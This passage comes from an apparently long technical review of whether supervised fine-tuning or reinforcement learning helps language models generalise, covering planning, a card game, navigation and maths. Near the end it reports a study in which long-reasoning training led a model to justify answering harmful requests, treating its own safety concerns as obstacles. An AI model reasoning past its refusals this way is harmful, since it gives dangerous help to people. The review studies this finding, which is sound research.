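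Because this variant was trained on renamed problems, it tests whether a model can learn to plan without familiar names, but not whether the original model relied on them. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, tested for such reliance in Qwen2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on plain-English descriptions of eight domains. The model solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems and all the new problems in a delivery domain. When misleading words replaced the names in these two domains, none of its plans was even legal. It often repeated actions from the training domains instead of using those in the prompt.

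However, models do not always rely on names. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) prompted models to write Python programs that solve planning problems. The models sometimes did better when the problems used meaningless symbols.

The short format tested sensitivity to layout. It removed step numbers, brackets and an end marker from the plans, and a program restored them before checking. Most of the fall in the average came from Blocksworld, which dropped from 90% to 4%. But the original model's Blocksworld score had also fallen from 96% to 50% and then risen to 90% over its three epochs. With only one run per variant, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the format and how much from unstable training.

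### Using the checker as a reward

SFT trains the model to copy one reference plan, although a problem may have many valid ones. RL with a plan checker can reward any of them. Belcamino and colleagues started from the short-format model after one epoch of SFT, when 51.9% of its plans were valid. For each problem, the model wrote three plans and VAL determined their rewards:

- +1 for a valid plan
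- +0.1 for a plan with only legal actions that misses the goal
- −0.1 for a plan that breaks a precondition
- 0 for a syntax error or other failure

After half an epoch of RL, 80.1% of the model's plans were valid, so it had plateaued after one and a half epochs in total, compared with three for the original model. This did not save time, because each RL epoch took about five times as long. RL largely undid the damage from the short format, raising Blocksworld from 4% to 92%, but Parking fell from 62% to 14%.

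The reward scheme may have done little to teach the model to aim for the goal. If training divided each plan's weight by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, as is usual, a valid plan grouped with two illegal ones would get a weight of +1.41. A legal plan that made no progress toward the goal would get the same weight if it were grouped with two illegal ones. If all three plans were legal but made no progress, the model would learn nothing from them.

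A simpler way to use a checker is to discard the invalid plans and apply SFT to the rest. Corrêa and colleagues prove that this moves the weights in the same direction as a basic form of RL with a reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise:

$$\nabla J = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $N$ is the number of plans the model wrote, and $N_+$ is the number of valid ones. Invalid plans have a reward of zero, so they add nothing to the gradient. If only 4% of the plans are valid, the RL gradient is 4% of the size of the SFT gradient, which helps explain why Belcamino and colleagues needed some SFT first.

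In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, five rounds of this training raised the number of rover problems solved from 41 to about 206 out of 1,000. They trained a separate model for each domain and tested it on the same set of problems that its training plans came from. The gain shows that a model can improve from its own successes, but not that the improvement transfers to another domain.

### More domains and larger models

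Huang and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which solved 99.3% of new problems from its eight training domains but none from two unseen ones, Storage and the Tower of Hanoi. Shuffling the order of the rules and facts in the training prompts raised the share of legal plans on the unseen domains from 20.1% to 75.5%, but none of the plans reached the goal. As in Belcamino and colleagues' study, the model could learn to follow unfamiliar rules without learning to use them to reach a goal.

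Huang and colleagues trained the model further with RL on longer problems from the original eight domains. Invalid plans received partial credit for the longest unbroken run of actions they shared with a reference plan, so four matching actions in a row out of ten scored 0.4. The share of valid plans on the unseen domains rose from 0% to 12.5%, in line with the common claim that RL generalises better than SFT.

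Partial credit gives a model more guidance towards the goal than a fixed reward for any legal plan, which may be why RL helped here and not in Belcamino and colleagues' study, though the models also differed in size. The gain was also fragile. When Huang and colleagues applied the same RL to a version they had first trained to correct its own mistakes, it scored 0% on the unseen domains. The 12.5% is an average over two domains, and pretraining data probably contain many solutions to the Tower of Hanoi.

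A model trained on a similar number of domains can transfer if it represents problems differently. *GADAR* (2026) trained a system that ranks possible actions instead of writing a plan as text. After training on seven domains, it solved an average of 22.6% of large problems from the eighth, compared with 3.3% for random choices. On one unseen domain it scored 68%, while a control that used a shared vocabulary of symbols from all the domains scored 0%. The small number of training domains therefore cannot fully explain Belcamino and colleagues' result.

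Transfer might also be easier if the language model left the search to another program. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a model learns through RL to translate ordinary-language descriptions into PDDL, and a conventional planner then searches for a plan. Because such a planner works in any domain, the model would only have to transfer its skill at writing PDDL.

Some studies that report generalisation across domains do not test on unseen domains. In *SafeGen-LLM*, for example, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) define such generalisation as solving new problems in each domain of a given collection, and they trained on all four domains in their collection.

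The most capable general models can already plan in many domains without this kind of fine-tuning. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of problems in four standard test sets, two of which disguise the names of familiar domains. This shows that a language model can plan well even when the names give no help. Gemini's developers may have trained it on similar problems, so we can't tell from this result how it learned to plan.

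Nobody in these studies trained a language model to write plans for hundreds of domains and then tested it on new ones. *Reasoning Core* (2025) makes such an experiment possible by generating random domains, each with its own actions, preconditions and effects. If every training problem came from a different domain, memorising the rules of earlier domains would not help, and the model would have to use the rules in the prompt.

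## A card game and a navigation task: supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

In the planning experiments, RL did not help the smallest model on unseen domains. The popular claim that RL generalises better than SFT comes from simpler tests where only one rule changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task, each in text and image versions.

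### One changed rule in each task

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the shifted test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt states the rule each time.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, work through a hand with an ace, a 3, a king and a 6:

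| Rule | Values | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| King counts as 10 | 1, 3, 10, 6 | (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 |
| King counts as 13 | 1, 3, 13, 6 | (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 |

When the king counts as 13, the first formula gives 33, so the model must find a new one. It must also calculate with card values above 10, which never occurred in training. The test therefore changes both the rule and the range of numbers.

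In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along real streets. During training it answers with compass directions, such as "north", but in the shifted test it must answer "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". The change should be easy, because the directions in the printed examples contain both forms, as in "turn right to face northwest".

Chu and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B the answer format, then continued training with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. SFT trained the model on one correct answer per prompt. In RL, a program scored each answer and flagged wrong ones, and the model could then try again. In the card game, it had up to five attempts. A correct formula scored +5, a legal formula with the wrong total −1, and a formula with numbers that were not in the hand −2.

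### Scores after the change

The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests, in per cent. The last two rows keep the rules and change what the images show.

| Task | Change | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
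| Navigation, images | Left and right | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Cities around the world instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the test on other cities had only 18 routes, so the sizes of the changes there are uncertain. On that test, the model completed one fewer route after SFT and eleven more after RL.

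The two navigation rows with a changed rule count correct steps, not completed routes. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. In the text version, the fall to 1.3% probably exaggerates what the model lost. "Forward" is the right answer to many steps under both rules, but the printed routes begin with a turn, and an attempt ends after two wrong answers. A model that cannot express the first turn therefore never reaches the "forward" steps it could get right. In one printed failure, the overtrained model answers "northwest" although the prompt allows only left and right. It may have identified the correct direction but expressed it in the old vocabulary.

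Chu and colleagues plot the scores on the trained rules but don't give the numbers. In a summary, Jin and colleagues report that RL raised scores on the trained rule by 15.3 points in the text card game and 27.4 in the image version, compared with 3.5 and 3.0 on the changed rule. Most of the gain in the card game therefore did not carry over. In text navigation, 11.0 of the 15.0 points did.

Early in Jin and colleagues' own SFT runs on the text card game, the model solved 24.8% of hands under the trained rule and 16.2% under the changed one. By the last checkpoint (a saved stage of training), its score had risen to 76.1% under the trained rule and fallen to 4.7% under the changed one.

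### Proposed causes

Chu and colleagues suspected at first that their SFT data were too uniform. They added examples with mistakes and messages from the checking program, but accuracy on the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation is inherent in SFT. But the added examples still used a single value for face cards, so the model could learn them without reading the rule.

Practice at revising answers may explain part of RL's advantage. In the text card game, RL added 0.5 points on the changed rule when Chu and colleagues allowed one attempt, and 6.0 points when they allowed ten. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. In RL, one reward for the whole response applies equally to writing an answer and to deciding whether to keep it. In SFT, every token adds a term to the loss, so 200 tokens of working far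 outweigh a short decision to stop or try again. In their arithmetic experiments, RL improved the decisions more than the answers.

A hand of cards, like a planning problem, can have several correct answers, and Jin and colleagues point out that SFT makes the ones missing from its training data less likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) instead attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own answers. It found that SFT lost more than RL on other tasks for a similar gain on the target task.

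Another possibility is that Chu and colleagues compared the methods too late in training. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested many checkpoints. With the same Llama model, accuracy on the changed rule rose until checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy on the trained rule kept rising. They also started RL from 16 different SFT checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B. Five of them show the pattern, in per cent:

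| SFT checkpoint | Trained rule, before RL | Trained rule, after RL | Changed rule, before RL | Changed rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL raised the changed-rule score when it started from any checkpoint between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any other. The test had 234 hands, so a three-point difference is only seven hands, but improvements at eight consecutive checkpoints are unlikely to be luck. The best score after RL was 19.7%, the same as SFT alone had reached at checkpoint 100. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores an ability that long SFT has damaged, rather than creating a new one.

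Chu and colleagues had already found that RL failed without any SFT, because the model wrote long, unstructured answers, including a Python program meant to search for the formula. They also found that RL could not recover the accuracy lost in a heavily overtrained SFT checkpoint.

### The hidden reward in supervised fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the cause in the SFT loss itself, by rewriting it as a form of RL. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, RL moves the weights in a direction called the policy gradient:

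$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The average is over answers sampled from the model. SFT samples nothing and moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the example answer. Three steps turn this into the form above:

1. Write it as a sum over all possible answers, with a factor $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ that is 1 for the example and 0 for every other answer.
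2. Multiply and divide each term by the model's probability of that answer, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$.
3. Read the sum, now weighted by $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, as an average over answers sampled from the model.

In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

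SFT behaves like RL that rewards only the example, with a reward equal to one divided by the probability the model gives that example. At a probability of 0.5 the reward is 2, and at 0.01 it is 100. Wu and colleagues argue that these very large rewards make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare examples.

The algebra is correct, but the argument about instability is weaker. A model would sample the answer with the reward of 100 only once in a hundred attempts, so its average contribution is no larger than that of a reward of 2 received half the time. SFT doesn't sample, so these rare, huge rewards never occur in it. The rewriting does show how much weight SFT gives to unlikely answers. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

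Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), Wu and colleagues' remedy, multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}\big(p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the factor as a fixed number. The factor cancels the division by the probability, so the hidden reward becomes 1 for every example. Training then raises each token's probability instead of its logarithm.

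A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, SFT pushes the score up with a strength of $1-p$, and DFT with a strength of $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the example token | Hidden reward in SFT | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
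| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

DFT gives likely tokens almost the same weight as SFT does, and very unlikely tokens almost none. This helps if an unlikely token is noise or just one of many ways to phrase a step, but if the token carries new information, the model barely learns it.

### What dynamic fine-tuning improved

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in per cent:

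| Model | Untuned | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On some of the harder tests, SFT lowered models' scores while DFT raised them. The smaller Qwen model scored 15.9% on olympiad problems before fine-tuning, 12.6% after SFT and 27.1% after DFT. When Wu and colleagues trained this model on its own correct answers, DFT averaged 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for the best RL method they tried. DFT also did better than SFT on most programming tests.

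SFT raised accuracy on factual questions about Wikipedia content from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The calculation above predicts this, since the answer to an unfamiliar question starts with a low probability.

The mathematics results support the method more than the theory behind it. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, but when Wu and colleagues weighted each answer by that probability, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.8%, no better than without training. They explain that these probabilities are too small to be useful: an answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the derivation token by token, which better matches the version that works. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT's objective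 usually approximates the RL objective more closely than SFT's does.

Later tests found drawbacks to DFT. According to *PriFT* (2026), tokens that are likely early in training receive larger updates, which make them even more likely. Many soon approach a probability of 1, while unlikely tokens stay near zero. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT had a smaller generalisation gap than SFT but a limited capacity to fit very complex data.

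None of these experiments changed a rule stated in the prompt, so it is unknown whether DFT would have helped a model count the king as 13. Changing the loss also can't fix unsuitable data. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that training on solutions with high reward scores harmed small models' mathematical reasoning under both SFT and DFT.

### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

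In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the shifted Sokoban tests, numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols replaced the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

Lin and colleagues first reproduced the failure, which also removed a doubt about the original experiment. The prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule gives the new card values, but its description of the answer format still counts face cards as 10. This contradiction may be only a misprint. Lin and colleagues' template gives the same rule in both places, and SFT on bare answers still failed.

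Their explanation is that a model trained on one fixed instruction learns to ignore it, because only the cards or the position of the boxes ever change. To test this, they gave the models the new instruction but marked the answers by the old one. A model that ignores the instruction should still do well. In Sokoban, Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%. In the card game, Llama scored 68%, close to its 71% on the ordinary test, but Qwen scored only 1%, so the explanation fits only three of the four cases.

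Lin and colleagues then tried two changes to the training data:

- Varied instructions. In Sokoban, each prompt assigned four random words to the four directions. In the card game, the value of face cards varied between prompts, for example 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9.
- Worked reasoning. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, which had already had RL training on the same task, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Lin and colleagues kept the correct ones as examples.

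The table gives the percentage of hands solved, first for Qwen and then for Llama:

| Training | Face cards worth 10 (trained) | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | A card worth 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Bare answers, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
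| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

Lin and colleagues write that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but the table doesn't support this for the original test, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. On that test, varied rules alone left both models at 7% or below, while worked reasoning raised them to 86% even with a single fixed rule.

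Memorised formulas could explain the difference. There are only 715 ways to choose four values from 1 to 10, counting repeats, and Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 hands, so almost every solvable combination had probably appeared in training. A model that has learned to read a jack as 5 can reuse the formula it memorised for the same four numbers, but it has none for a hand with a 13. The models trained on worked reasoning solved at least 80% of hands containing a number from 14 to 19, which no training hand had included, so they must have learned to search and calculate.

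In Sokoban, varied instructions mattered more than worked reasoning. With arbitrary symbols for the directions, Qwen solved none of the puzzles after training on bare answers, 22% after training on worked reasoning alone, 84% after bare answers with varied instructions, and 100% after worked reasoning with varied instructions. With RL, it solved 55%.

The comparison with RL favours SFT in some respects. The SFT examples came from a newer model that had learned the task through RL, so SFT was partly copying the results of RL. The RL baseline was also weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on worked reasoning. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which makes every method look somewhat better and hides the late decline that Jin and colleagues found.

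The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original paper's title. SFT on bare answers under one fixed instruction ties a model to the old rule, and this holds for several models and for a second game. RL from a suitable starting point does less damage and sometimes repairs it. But models trained with the same SFT loss followed new rules once the examples showed how to work out an answer, so memorisation is not inherent in SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* also attributes much of the gap between SFT and RL to the training data, in tests of transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

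## Mathematical reasoning: when supervised fine-tuning transfers to other subjects

The card game changes only one rule within a single task, but developers who train models on mathematics usually hope the gains will transfer to science, programming and everyday questions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with RL kept or improved their other abilities far more often than those trained with SFT.

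Published models differ in many ways besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a plain pretrained model, on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote worked solutions, and they kept only those with the right answer. For RL, the reward depended only on the final answer. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of each kind, in per cent:

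| Tests | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, common sense, following instructions, spotting invented facts) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but their four scores average 51.0.)

SFT therefore transferred to other kinds of reasoning, and the losses were in the third group. Some of those losses are too large to be explained by forgetting. In one test, the model gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer contains invented information, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 35.7% before SFT and 2.3% after it. Its answers were probably too long or in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

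To compare models, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on a group of tests $g$ by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of tests and $R_b$ the score on test $b$. Relative gains give great weight to tests where the model started with a low score. On the planning test, SFT raised accuracy from 10.7% to 68.6%, a relative gain of 541%, which outweighs everything else in its group. The formula gives about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL on other reasoning when applied to the individual scores, but the paper reports 68.6 and 79.6. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, gets 741 because it barely improved at mathematics and the formula divides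 by that small gain.

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to drift inside the model. They projected the model's internal states onto the two main directions of those states and measured how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics, it moved 19.2 for SFT and 8.5 for RL. But on the third group of tests, where the scores differed most, the distances were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9). Their other measure fits the explanation better, since SFT changed the model's token probabilities more than RL did on every kind of task.

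### Eight passes instead of one

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that such experiments had stopped too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, again with solutions by Qwen3-32B. Each solution contained a long chain of thought, with false starts and checks, followed by a short summary and the answer.

After one epoch, the results were similar to the earlier ones. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%. Accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. On the yes-or-no test of invented information, where the score of Huan and colleagues' model had collapsed, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 76.0%, which supports the view that the collapse was a formatting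 problem.

Ren and colleagues then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent, with the length of the science answers in tokens:

| Epochs | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Length of science answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
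| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

The last column suggests that the early dip occurred because the model had learned to write at great length before it learned to reach a conclusion. Many answers probably ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Memorising the solutions cannot explain the dip, because after a quarter of an epoch the model had seen only a quarter of them, once each.

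The dip was also short. Scores in programming and science had passed their starting level by the end of the first epoch, and only instruction-following took longer, at about four epochs. A study that stops after one epoch therefore misses most of the gain in other subjects, but it does not necessarily test the model when its scores are lowest.

The pattern held when Ren and colleagues used solutions from another teacher model or trained on programming problems. It was less complete in other model families. Granite-4.1-8B ended training at 50.2% in science, up from 31.6%, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3% by the end.

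Longer training adds both repetition and updates to the weights. To separate them, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, seen once | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, seen eight times | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, seen eight times, in larger batches | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

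The first two rows involve the same amount of text, and repeating examples gave clearly higher scores. The number of updates mattered little by itself, since the earlier one-epoch run made only 80 updates on the 20,000 examples, with larger batches, and its science score was two points below the first row. Using eight times as many different examples, as in the last row, added another three or four points in most columns.

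Repetition also gives a model more chances to memorise the solutions, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how many it could recite. But a model could not answer a chemistry question by reciting them. Memorisation and transfer may have increased together, as they did in the rote-learning experiments with invented people.

### What the solutions have to contain

Eight epochs did not help with every kind of solution. Ren and colleagues compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples on Qwen3-14B-Base:

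| Solutions | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and summary | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Summary only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written, uneven quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The first three training sets use the same problems. Training on the human-written solutions, which are short and often skip steps, made the model worse at everything in the table. Several earlier studies of SFT used this kind of data, so the solutions may have caused some of the failures they attributed to SFT.

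The last row is the strongest evidence that something other than content transferred. In the game, Countdown, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Its solutions contain no science and almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model cannot have stored the answers to graduate-level science questions during fine-tuning, yet its score on them improved by 11 points. The solutions do show a way of working, in which the model tries something, checks it, and goes back if it fails.

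A model apparently needs enough prior knowledge for training on the game to improve its mathematics. After this training, Qwen3-14B went from 77.8% to 91.5% on 500 standard mathematics problems, while InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started from lower scores, went only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

Size also mattered within one model family. After eight epochs of training on the long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on the same 500 problems and from 14.3% to 9.4% in science. Its science answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training. In one printed answer, it found the right candidates early, then kept repeating that it should check them until it ran out of space. Ren and colleagues conclude that small models imitate the look of careful reasoning. However, the model gained almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so their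 description of its results as marginal or negative on all tests is too harsh.

Comparing the two models' token probabilities on a sample of training solutions gives some idea of what the small model missed. The 14-billion-parameter model's probabilities were higher by the widest margin on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark where the reasoning changes direction.

The way of working learned from long reasoning also transferred to requests that the model should refuse. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of them before training, 23.3% after training on summaries only, and 53.7% after training on long reasoning. None of the training problems involved harmful content. The model's reasoning often mentioned the danger but then justified answering, for example because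 the reply would be educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep going when it met obstacles, and that it treated its own reasons for refusing as obstacles too.

An automatic count of such excuses partly supports this explanation. The excuses appeared in 6.3% of replies before training and 67.3% after training on long reasoning, and their frequency rose and fell with compliance across checkpoints. But they also appeared in 31.0% of replies after training on summaries only, which barely changed how often the model complied, so excuses alone were not enough to make it comply much more often.

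### When more epochs do harm

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, reached a much less favourable view of long training. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a set of school and competition problems with short solutions. Besides accuracy, they measured perplexity on the reference solutions to unseen problems:

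$$\text{ppl} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens of the reference solution a geometric mean probability of a quarter. When a model overfits, perplexity normally rises and accuracy falls. Here, perplexity on a set of school mathematics problems grew 4.5-fold between epochs 3 and 10, while accuracy barely changed, going from 75.6% to 76.4%. Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorisation.

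They give the same explanation that Jin and colleagues gave for the card game, which is that SFT lowers the probability of valid solutions missing from its training data. The model can still reach the right answer by its usual route, but it assigns almost no probability to solutions that take a different route.

The later model had also memorised more by a direct measure. A membership-inference test based on the loss scored 72.2 at separating training examples from unseen ones, compared with 58.5 at epoch 3 (50 is chance). The later model was more overconfident, and it solved fewer problems than the earlier model when Ruan and colleagues allowed three or more attempts at each. Adding a harmless opening sentence to the prompt, such as a promise to work step by step, lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model.

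On six tests from other sources, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Almost half of this small loss came from a four-option science and mathematics test, on which accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test was probably measuring format again. The other five tests are all sets of mathematics problems, so this is a much smaller shift than going from mathematics to programming or following instructions.

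### Reconciling the two results

The learning rate and its schedule explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues extended their training to 16 epochs under three schedules. When the learning rate decayed as usual, scores held steady or kept rising. When it stayed constant at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. At a constant $10^{-4}$, almost all scores fell, including those in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again. Several test scores in the constant-rate runs dipped, recovered and then declined, so the early failure and the late one can both occur in the same run.

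However, Ruan and colleagues' learning rate also decayed, so a constant rate cannot have caused their result. Their higher rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ is also not easy to compare, because LoRA usually needs higher rates than full fine-tuning. They found that lower rates only delayed the rise in perplexity, which appeared even in full fine-tuning at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a twenty-fifth of the rate in Ren and colleagues' main runs.

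The amount of training differed more than the number of epochs suggests. Ren and colleagues trained their model for eight epochs, or about 164,000 solutions, counting repeats. Ruan and colleagues' model had been trained on 300,000 by epoch 3, when they still considered it normal, and on a million by epoch 10. Many MetaMathQA examples are also variants of the same original problems, so even one epoch involves repetition.

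The length of the solutions may also matter. A model can fit a short solution in a pass or two, and further passes mainly teach it the exact wording. A solution of many thousands of tokens, with its changes of direction, takes longer to learn. This would explain why Ruan and colleagues' models did best on other sources after the first epoch, in a separate comparison of checkpoints, while Ren and colleagues' models were still improving after the fourth. But length is not the whole explanation, because eight epochs on the summaries alone also left Qwen3-14B better at science and programming than before.

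The two studies may not contradict each other. Ren and colleagues did not report perplexity on unseen solutions, so their best models could be over-memorised as Ruan and colleagues define it. If so, the harm was small compared with the models' gain of more than 20 points in science.

### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, using the same problems and 640 updates for each. SFT reached 66.0% on competition mathematics and RL reached 19.7%. This is weak evidence about RL in general, because Huan and colleagues had used RL to bring the same base model to 55.7% on that competition. Using the same number of updates does not make the comparison fair, because the two methods learn from different amounts of text.

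In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou and colleagues matched the amount of text instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the model wrote eight solutions to each. SFT on the same problems normally uses one solution each, so it sees an eighth as many. They raised the number in stages:

1. One correct solution for each problem that the model had managed to solve during RL, about 10,000 in total.
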